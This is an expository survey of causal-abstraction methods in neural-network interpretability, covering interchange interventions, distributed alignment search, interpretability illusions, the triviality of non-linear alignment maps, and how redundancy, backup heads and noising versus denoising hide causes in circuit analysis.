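The low-level model is the network. Its variables are the activations, and the weights determine how each activation depends on earlier ones. The high-level model is the algorithm, which has only a few variables, each with a function that computes it from the others. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm a set of activations and a rule for translating their values into a value of that variable. Activations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm stay unassigned.

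*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a tiny network whose alignment with an algorithm a reader can check by hand. The network performs a task called hierarchical equality, in which it decides whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or both contain different ones. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the network, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). If the first two items match, both activations are zero. If they differ, exactly one is positive. The algorithm's first check corresponds to this pair of neurons, with the rule "same if the two activations are equal". Neither neuron is enough alone, because each is also zero in half of the cases where the items differ.

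For the algorithm to be a true abstraction of the network, two routes must lead to the same place. One can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm:

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. ω maps i to an intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's state to a state of the algorithm. An ordinary run is the case where i does nothing, so the outputs have to match as well.

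The equation doesn't require the algorithm to be simple. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions also doesn't reveal where in the network a variable is. The alignment specifies the location by assigning each variable its own non-overlapping block of activations.

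### Moving a sum from one run to another

Nobody can try every possible intervention on a network. Researchers sample them instead, using interchange interventions, which are activation patches that test whether a part of the network plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. Take a network that adds three numbers, and suppose that it works like this:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). The test has four steps.

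1. Run the algorithm on the source. S is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set S to 9. Since c is still 3, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and store the activations that the alignment assigns to S.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the stored ones, and see whether the output is 12.

Without intervention, the network returns 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so 12 would match neither. An output of 6 would suggest that the network does not use these activations. An output of 15 would suggest that they carry all three numbers, and 9 would suggest that they carry only one.

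However, an output of 12 does not prove S. If the activations held b + c instead, the patch would bring over 5 + 6 = 11, and adding the base's a would again give 12. This happens because every number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so patching in the sum of any two raises the total by 6. A source of (4, 5, 10) would distinguish the hypotheses, since the output would still be 12 under S but 16 under b + c. A good test therefore needs many pairs of inputs, including pairs for which rival algorithms give different outputs.

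Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. If the two agree on 870 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 87%. Even a score of 100% covers only the interventions that researchers tried.

### Distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network, each variable had two neurons to itself. Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Suppose that the adding network has a layer of just two neurons (an invented case):

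n₁ = 4S − 3c

n₂ = 3S + 4c

output = (n₁ + 7n₂) / 25

| What the patch brings over from the source | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 21 | 6 |
| n₁ | 18 | 21 | 6.6 |
| n₂ | 3 | 51 | 14.4 |
| Both neurons | 18 | 51 | 15 |
| The direction that carries S | 27 | 39 | 12 |

Someone who patched one neuron at a time would conclude that the network has no S. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees gives S its own axis. The new coordinates are (4n₁ + 3n₂)/5, which equals 5S, and (4n₂ − 3n₁)/5, which equals 5c. The experimenter replaces the first coordinate with its value from the source run, 45, leaves the second at 15, and rotates back. The last row of the table shows the result.

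Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, in 2023 to find such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates to assign to each variable. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, the program repeats three steps over a large set of input pairs:

1. It runs the network on the source, rotates the layer's activations and stores the coordinates assigned to the variable.
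2. It runs the network on the base up to that layer, rotates, overwrites those coordinates, rotates back, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual.
3. It compares the output with the algorithm's output under the same intervention, and adjusts the rotation slightly to make that output more probable.

The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the program did not train on. These pairs also need to be varied, because a wrong direction can give the right output for a single pair. In the example, the direction at about −72 degrees mixes S with c, but it also gives 12 for this base and source.

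On the hierarchical equality task, researchers could not align the algorithm with groups of neurons in a trained network, but they could after rotating its hidden layer. The third step is the weak point, because DAS looks for any direction that produces the right output, and the network may not rely on that direction.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the two can come apart. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden neurons:

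h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃, and h₁ has no effect on the output. The second neuron, h₂, is called dormant because it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, changes each of them by half the difference between the inputs, so h₁ goes from 1 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the direction carried the input. But the direction varies with the input only through h₁ and affects the output only through h₂.

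They then found a similar case in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than the repeated "John". They used DAS to look for a single direction encoding the order of the two names. One search covered the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little according to the circuit Wang and colleagues described. Another covered the residual stream after the same layer. The table's second column gives the fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a share of its original size. A fall of 100% means the average difference is zero.

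| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

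Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the patch left out the component of the direction that doesn't affect later computation. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the effect, since the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The MLP can contain many such directions, because at least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

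They do not reject DAS, and they use the direction in the residual stream as their example of its success. That direction kept most of its effect when the unread part was removed, and it was similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

Several inventors of the method objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test from the third row of the table to h₃, the neuron that carries the signal in the toy network. Part of that neuron's direction lies along a combination of h₂ and h₃ whose effects cancel in the output. Without this part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. In their view, networks normally represent things this way, with activations varying in directions that later layers ignore.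 They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch flipped at most 4.2% of the answers, and a result that low would usually mean that the search had found nothing. Their own study of Alpaca, a larger language model, reached an accuracy of about 85%.

The first argument succeeds against using that test on its own. It is weaker against the result for the whole MLP, which does not depend on the test. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes, since rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, a rotation with the same effect would have to mix activations from different components. On the low flip rate, they point out that several components usually share such a signal, and that three with this much influence would reliably change the answer. The remaining disagreement is partly about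 what a successful patch should be taken to show. If an experimenter can use a direction to control the output, that is a causal fact about the network, but it is weak evidence about how the network reaches its answer when nobody intervenes.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general check: comparing the effect of patching any learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that if a state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the direction had an effect of 46.7 points and patching the whole state −8, so the rest must account for roughly −55.

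Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. DAS usually learns a direction that makes the desired answer as probable as possible, so its training rewards overshooting. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of replacing the input instead, most of the excess vanished. By their standard, even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream overshoots somewhat, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

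### Maps that can fit anything

A rotation is a modest way to re-express a layer's activations, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits researchers to it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the limit. They define an alignment map as any reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, some of which then stand for the algorithm's variables. DAS in its original form allows only linear maps of this kind. With no restriction on the map, they proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

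- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

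These conditions are fairly mild for language models, except for the requirement of perfect performance. The second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the last layer of a language model may be unable to produce some tokens, but this seems to be rare.

The proof builds something close to a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and encode enough information in each coordinate to determine the algorithm's variables. An interchange intervention then creates combinations of coordinates that never occur in an ordinary run. The map sends each combination to an otherwise unused activation that happens to make the network produce the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused activations, because there are uncountably many activations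 and only countably many combinations.

A roundabout way to add three numbers is to compute S = a − b and then output S + 2b + c. This also returns 6 for (1, 2, 3). If a network that adds small whole numbers meets the assumptions, then by the theorem it implements this algorithm just as fully as the one that computes S = a + b and then adds c.

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some, using reversible neural networks of various sizes for the non-linear maps. In their clearest experiment, they knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that one. The task was to decide whether (A and B) or (B and C) holds, where A, B and C each check whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes the two "and" statements first. The other computes "A or C" and combines it with B. In a network trained to use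 the first algorithm, linear maps at the second layer gave that algorithm a score close to 100% and its rival about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. A second network, trained to use the rival, gave the reverse result, with about 65% for the wrong algorithm. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared in both networks.

A small untrained network, with random weights, also passed, scoring more than 80% on hierarchical equality, where chance was again 50%. The team then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification. Their algorithm had a single inner variable, which recorded whether the giver in the second sentence was the first or the second person named. Of the four model sizes tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with all four, and with random weights the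 score was 100% or close to it at every size. The largest model starts to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training. The score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. But they fall short of it for one hierarchical equality algorithm, which only stores the first item and stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but on 1.28 million it never got above 55%. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small for the complicated function their proof describes.

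Linear maps may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, while flexible maps may perform the computation themselves, and there is no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. Researchers had the same problem with probes, since a complex probe can learn a task on its own. They turned to interventions partly to escape this problem, but it recurs when they choose what to intervene on.

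### Rocks and implementations

Philosophers had met a version of this problem decades earlier, when Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that naive accounts of computation make it trivial. On such accounts, an object implements a program whenever someone can match the object's successive states to the program's. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of distinct states, which could be labeled as the steps of almost any program. David Chalmers answered in 1996 that the object must also have parts that correspond to the parts of the program, with causal relations that mirror the program's, including for runs that never take place. The rock fails this test because pushing it into its third state early need not produce the fourth.

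Causal abstraction is a precise version of roughly what Chalmers demanded. The theorem shows that, for networks that meet the five assumptions, every algorithm that computes the right outputs satisfies this demand. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a bizarre map, because the map still gives an experimenter real control over the network, of just the kind the algorithm describes. But they deny that every implementation explains much. For example, a circuit for hierarchical equality might check the first pair and then compute the final answer from all four items in a single step, without checking the second pair separately. The second pair matches exactly when the final answer agrees with the first check, so a reversible recoding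 of these two values recovers the missing check. On their account, this circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. To set the first check without changing the second, however, an experimenter would have to fix a value and also replace the function that computes the answer. Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit "really" uses that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about good explanation, not implementation.

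A good explanation, in their view, predicts what the system will do in untested cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by a general method, the same method should work for arrows, whereas a lookup table would have no entry for them. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables that helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

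Some of Sutter and colleagues' own results support this answer. In their main experiments with Pythia, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained version, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. This was only one experiment on one model, but it separated a network that can do the task from one that cannot, without restricting the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard also write that Sutter and colleagues found the maps very hard to learn. This was true for the algorithm that stores the first item, but the non-linear maps succeeded in the main experiments on indirect object identification.

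New inputs of the same kind are a much weaker test. In the experiment with two rival algorithms, the inputs were random vectors, so practically every test case was new, and non-linear maps still fitted both algorithms. Researchers have to hold out cases that differ from the training data in a way that matters to the algorithm, and choosing those cases takes judgement.

Restricting the map to linear functions identified the right algorithm in that experiment. The restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which small recurrent networks are known to violate. In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, so linear maps may be a sensible default for now. A compromise is to report how complex a map must be to succeed. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, only large maps worked at the beginning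 of training. Later, maps with one or two layers were enough, and at the end a linear map came close. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify concluding from this that the trained model encodes the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting.

Neither remedy would have caught the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP, because the direction was linear and its effect carried over to new names and templates. Patching the whole MLP exposed it, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm also needs that comparison.

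### Where the algorithm comes from

DAS searches for the place where a network stores a variable, but someone has to propose the variable first. Millière and Buckner accordingly describe high-level causal models as hypotheses about what a network computes. Later versions of DAS automate more of the search but still need an algorithm to start from. One learns how many coordinates to assign to a variable, and another uses a second neural network to look for the right location.

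A low score is hard to interpret because it may mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the researcher chose the wrong layer or too few coordinates, or that the map was poorly trained. Sutter and colleagues repeated their Pythia experiment on versions of the model trained from different random starting points. One version had learned the task, but they could not find a good map for it. They suspect that better training settings would have helped.

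A high score supports the proposed algorithm only against the alternatives that researchers tested, and several algorithms may fit the same network. The algorithm may also be too coarse to explain much. For example, the one proposed for indirect object identification has a single variable and then produces the name in one step. Passing the test doesn't show whether the model detects the repeated name and steers attention away from it, as the circuit in GPT-2 small does.

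Hypotheses can start small, though. One of the algorithms for hierarchical equality contains only the check on the first pair and treats everything else as a single step. A researcher can confirm that part, then divide the remaining step and test again. Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that good guesses are possible, because people look for short, general algorithms and there is some evidence that training also favours compact solutions. This is encouraging for arithmetic or comparing pairs, where short algorithms exist, but less so for judgements such as whether a remark is insulting, for which nobody has a short algorithm to propose.

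Hypotheses can also come from slower work on the network itself. Makelov and colleagues knew to look for the order of the names, and to do so between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, because Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit by hand. The same circuit gave them a reason to distrust the direction in the MLP.

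## Causes that interventions miss

Eight of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification are backup name movers. The team found them only because it ablated the regular name movers first and then looked again. A program that tests one component at a time would have little reason to keep them. Mueller argued in 2024 that such omissions are systematic, because they follow from what it means to test for a cause by intervening. His argument runs as follows:

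1. Causal methods in interpretability test for counterfactual dependence. They change one component and check whether the output changes.
2. An effect may not depend on its cause in this way, because something else would have produced the effect anyway.
3. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, so such causes are probably common in them.
4. Dependence does not always carry over along a chain. If B depends on A, and C depends on B, C may still not depend on A.
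5. Methods that test components one at a time will therefore miss some causes, and nobody can assume that the first node of a circuit affects the last.

Small examples are enough to prove that an effect need not depend on its cause, and that the last event in a chain need not depend on the first even when each event depends on the one before. Whether neural networks are redundant is an empirical question, and Mueller's evidence that they are is indirect. Engineers can delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance. Researchers have also found redundant encodings of abstract properties such as grammatical agreement.

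### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller takes his example of a hidden cause from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same time, and both rocks hit it. If either person had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. The breaking therefore depends on neither throw, but hardly anyone would conclude that neither caused it. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect at the same time.

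Two neurons that feed a third can be in the same position. Suppose that

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

and that both inputs are 1. Then B is min(1, 2) = 1. With A₁ set to 0, B is min(1, 1), which is still 1, and the same happens with A₂. With both set to 0, B falls to 0. A researcher who ablates the neurons separately measures two effects of zero, although together they account for all of B.

Now suppose that B = A₁ + A₂ and B starts at 2. Removing either neuron lowers B by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, so the individual effects add up to the joint effect. Having two neurons with the same function therefore isn't enough to hide their individual effects. The component that receives their signals must also respond little, or not at all, to the second one.

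Two causes may overlap only on the test data. Mueller imagines a question-answering model in which one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that promotes the names of countries. On questions that contain both kinds of term, ablating either neuron can have no visible effect because the other still activates the third. On questions about rivers, only the geographical neuron is active, so ablating it makes a visible difference.

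### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, the bottle is already broken when Billy's gets there. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, note that a model which records only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot distinguish this case from one in which both rocks hit at once. The model needs further variables, such as whether each rock hit. Interpretability researchers can obtain the equivalent information by looking at what a second component contributes during an ordinary run.

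The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are Mueller's first example of preemption. His other example comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied how a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model recalls facts. The researchers measured each layer's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the score of the model's preferred token, leaving aside any response from later layers. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

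Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still has backups, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

A backup can distort the measured effect of an ablation. Suppose a head contributes 3.0 to the logit difference, and its backup supplies 2.0 once the head is gone. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, a third of the head's contribution. Ablating only the backup changes nothing, because the backup contributes nothing while the head is working. Mueller concludes that simple ablations find the first cause and miss the backup.

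This is true only if the backup is partial. If it supplied the full 3.0, ablating the head would change nothing either, and the search would miss both. McGrath and colleagues prove this with a toy model in which a second component replaces exactly what the first one loses, so removing the first has zero total effect. The bottle example also has full backup, since stopping Suzy alone would not have saved the bottle.

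GPT-2 small comes close to this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers. The margin between the right and the wrong name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

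Models compensate less consistently when single heads are ablated on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, using a million tokens of training text for some of them. Many late heads showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

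Possibly 30% of this self-repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains, without any other component taking over the head's job.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that a backup switches on in the other cases either. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and located one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how other parts of the model responded. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Instead, most parts responded roughly in proportion:

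E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the part's contribution to the right verdict. λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 when it favours the opposite one. γ measures how strongly the part responds to the signal, and "own" is what the part contributes regardless of the signal. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and γ was negative for 52 of those. These 52 parts oppose the signal even in an ordinary run and oppose it less as it weakens, so on this account ablation reduces opposition that was already present.

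Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths to within a median of 9% of each part's range. This is stronger evidence against a sudden switch than for a straight line, since other smooth curves might fit as well. The main experiments also covered only one task, with one-word answers. Gong and colleagues' results partly support this account, because the backups in GPT-2 small were already contributing before any name movers were removed, and their contribution grew gradually as more were removed. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of what Mueller calls preemption differs from the story of Suzy and Billy. His warning about ablation would still hold, because the measured effect would still be smaller than the component's actual contribution.

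### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller's other main problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive. But it would be odd to say that the boulder causes the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger.

Let A be 1 if the boulder rolls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S be 1 if the hiker survives:

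B = A

S = not (A and not B)

In the story, all three are 1.

| Relation | Change | Result | Dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on A | Set A to 0 | B falls to 0 | Yes |
| S on B | Keep A at 1 and set B to 0 | S falls to 0 | Yes |
| S on A | Set A to 0 and let B follow | S stays at 1 | No |

The boulder endangers the hiker but also prompts the hiker to avoid it, and these two effects on survival cancel. Similarly, when an attention layer in Chinchilla raises a token's score, the late MLPs respond by lowering it. If the MLPs cancelled the whole increase, ablating the attention layer would leave the output unchanged, even though the layer drives the MLPs and the MLPs affect the output. In the experiments, the MLPs cancelled only part of the increase.

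Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. David Lewis insisted that it is, partly because transitivity helps with preemption. Suzy's throw can then count as a cause of the bottle breaking, by way of her rock's flight, even though Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise. Halpern and Pearl reject transitivity. They also report Hall's proposal to distinguish production, which is transitive, from dependence, which is not transitive and is the kind of causation that interpretability experiments measure.

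Mueller takes from Halpern two sets of conditions under which dependence does carry over from A through B to C. In the first set, there must be two values for each variable such that:

- if A = a₁, then B = b₁
- if B = b₁, then C = c₁
- if A = a₂, then B = b₂
- if A = a₂ and B = b₂, then C = c₂
- c₁ and c₂ are different

The hiker's story fails only the last condition, because the hiker survives with or without the boulder. A billiard shot in which one ball strikes a second, which sinks a third, meets all five conditions.

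The other set has two conditions. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and every causal path from A to C must run through B. The boulder fails the second condition because it also threatens the hiker directly. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, similarly finds that causation is transitive if the original cause is connected to the effect only through the intermediate node, which makes that node a causal bottleneck.

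Neither set of conditions is likely to hold between individual neurons. Each neuron receives signals from many others, so one input rarely determines its value. There are also too many routes around any one neuron. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so a signal that crosses two of these layers has more than nine million possible routes. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, but patching it reproduces the total effect regardless of the mechanism.

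An arrow in a circuit is a claim about only the two nodes it connects. Mueller recommends leaving open whether more distant nodes depend on each other unless there is a bottleneck between them. A search that keeps only nodes that affect the final output may drop the ones that explain how a later node got its value. But keeping every node that affects any other would make the graph too large to understand.

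### Succession features in Pythia-70M

Mueller illustrates the problem with a circuit that Marks and colleagues published in 2024. When a numbered list has reached "3", Pythia-70M continues it with "4". Marks and colleagues traced this behaviour through sparse autoencoder features and found two mechanisms. One copies patterns from earlier in the list, and the other promotes the next item in any ordered series. The second depends on a layer 3 attention feature with no incoming arrows, so the circuit does not show how the model recognises a series.

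Mueller reran the search using the activation of this layer-3 feature as the measure, instead of the difference between two output logits. The new search found a chain of features that the original circuit had left out. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with features for all commas and narrows to commas within lists of numbers. The inputs also showed that the layer-3 feature responds mainly to numerical series, so it is less general than its original description suggested.

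The search also found features that are active inside citations in a particular format. These may reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts, and Mueller would give them lower priority because they simplify the explanation less. He assigned the descriptions by hand and calls the example an anecdote. The early features may still affect the final answer, but too weakly for the original search to keep them. Even so, the example shows that a circuit can omit the steps a reader most needs, and that changing the measure can recover them.

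### Noising, denoising and sets of components

Mueller wants researchers to keep some local dependencies so that they can handle chains. He also recommends using varied data to find a circuit and deliberately different data to test it, which should help exclude features that matter only on a few inputs. He considers abandoning the counterfactual theory of causation but decides to keep it. Theories that define causes by regular succession cannot distinguish them from correlations, and theories based on the transfer of a conserved quantity do not obviously apply to a transformer. Counterfactual experiments remain the most practical option because researchers can set any activation to any value.

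The most direct way to handle redundancy is to intervene on several components at once. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that overdetermination is not an objection in principle to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can run a model on the same input as often as they like and test each cause in turn. This is right if they also switch off the other causes during each test, but then the number of combinations becomes a problem. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time instead of trying every combination.

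A less demanding remedy is to run each patching experiment in both directions. Take two inputs that call for different answers, such as "The manager" and "The managers". Ordinary activation patching, also called noising, puts one activation from the second input into a run on the first. Denoising does the reverse, putting one activation from the first input into a run on the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why the results can differ in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the table, each component is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second.

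| | A₁ and A₂ | A₁ or A₂ | A₁ + A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output with one at 1 and the other at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from noising one component | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change from denoising one component | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Found by | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |

The two rocks are an example of the "or" column. Researchers usually use noising, so they are more likely to miss redundant causes than joint ones. Mueller extends the idea to experiments without matched inputs. A researcher can ablate a component when it is active and also activate it when it would normally be inactive, then keep the component if either test changes the behaviour.

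In 2026 Mueller and others measured how much the choice between noising and denoising matters. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the result of noising equals the result of denoising plus an interaction term, which measures how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the table, the interaction is 1 for "and", −1 for "or" and 0 for the sum. One of the name movers in GPT-2 small had an effect of 2.575 under denoising, the highest of all 144 heads, but only 0.294 under noising, ranking twelfth. The interaction was −2.281, so noising, the usual procedure, missed almost 90% of the effect measured by denoising.

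Denoising, in turn, missed most of the heads that detect a repeated name and pass that information on. All nine of these duplicate token, induction and previous token heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. The second input contained no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads on its own had no effect.

The gap also depends on how much the two inputs differ. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the inputs differ by one word, the two procedures ranked the heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). For indirect object identification in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

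Interactions alone do not show what kind of redundancy is present. Four of the backup name movers had negative interactions, as in the "or" column, which suggests that they would matter more without the regular name movers. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effects of three of the four hardly changed, while the effect of another backup head, whose interaction was close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The team had to ablate groups of heads to discover this. Ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the 26 in the circuit, lowering the logit difference by 3.68 instead of 4.75. The heads outside the circuit help when it is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

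Mueller expected preemption to be easier to find than overdetermination, because researchers can remove the components they already know about and see what becomes important. Gong and colleagues turned this into an efficient procedure. They ablate each remaining head with and without the name movers in place, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are gone. This ranking scored 0.941 at recovering the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the first cause is removed.

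The procedure depends on knowing what to remove. When the team removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score averaged about 0.40. A first cause whose backup replaces it completely would be hard to identify by ablation, though denoising might find it.

### Looking for overdetermination in language models

Some researchers may accept missing a few causes to keep the search manageable. Mueller replies that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias researchers' overall understanding of the network. This worry is reasonable, but he gives no example of a kind of information that researchers have overlooked for this reason.

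The other objection is that the problem arises only if causes are all-or-nothing, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller points out that indirect effects don't carry over reliably along chains either. He adds that researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which makes the classification all-or-nothing again. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.998 with two inputs, 0.881 with one and 0.119 with none. Removing one input lowers it by 0.117, and removing both lowers it by 0.879. With a threshold of 0.2, a researcher would discard both inputs, although together they account for most of the activation.

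He also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He writes that components serving the same purpose usually add to each other's effects, so each remains detectable. In 2026 he and his co-authors still said only that overdetermination and preemption were likely to be frequent.

Overdetermination can arise in attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, compare this to a firing squad in which either of two soldiers' shots would be fatal. A head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose two positions hold the same information and each has a weight of 0.5. If a researcher removes one position's score before the model computes the weights, the other position gets the full weight and the head's output stays the same. Both positions contribute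 in the ordinary run, but either alone would be sufficient. This example does not show how often overdetermination happens in transformers.

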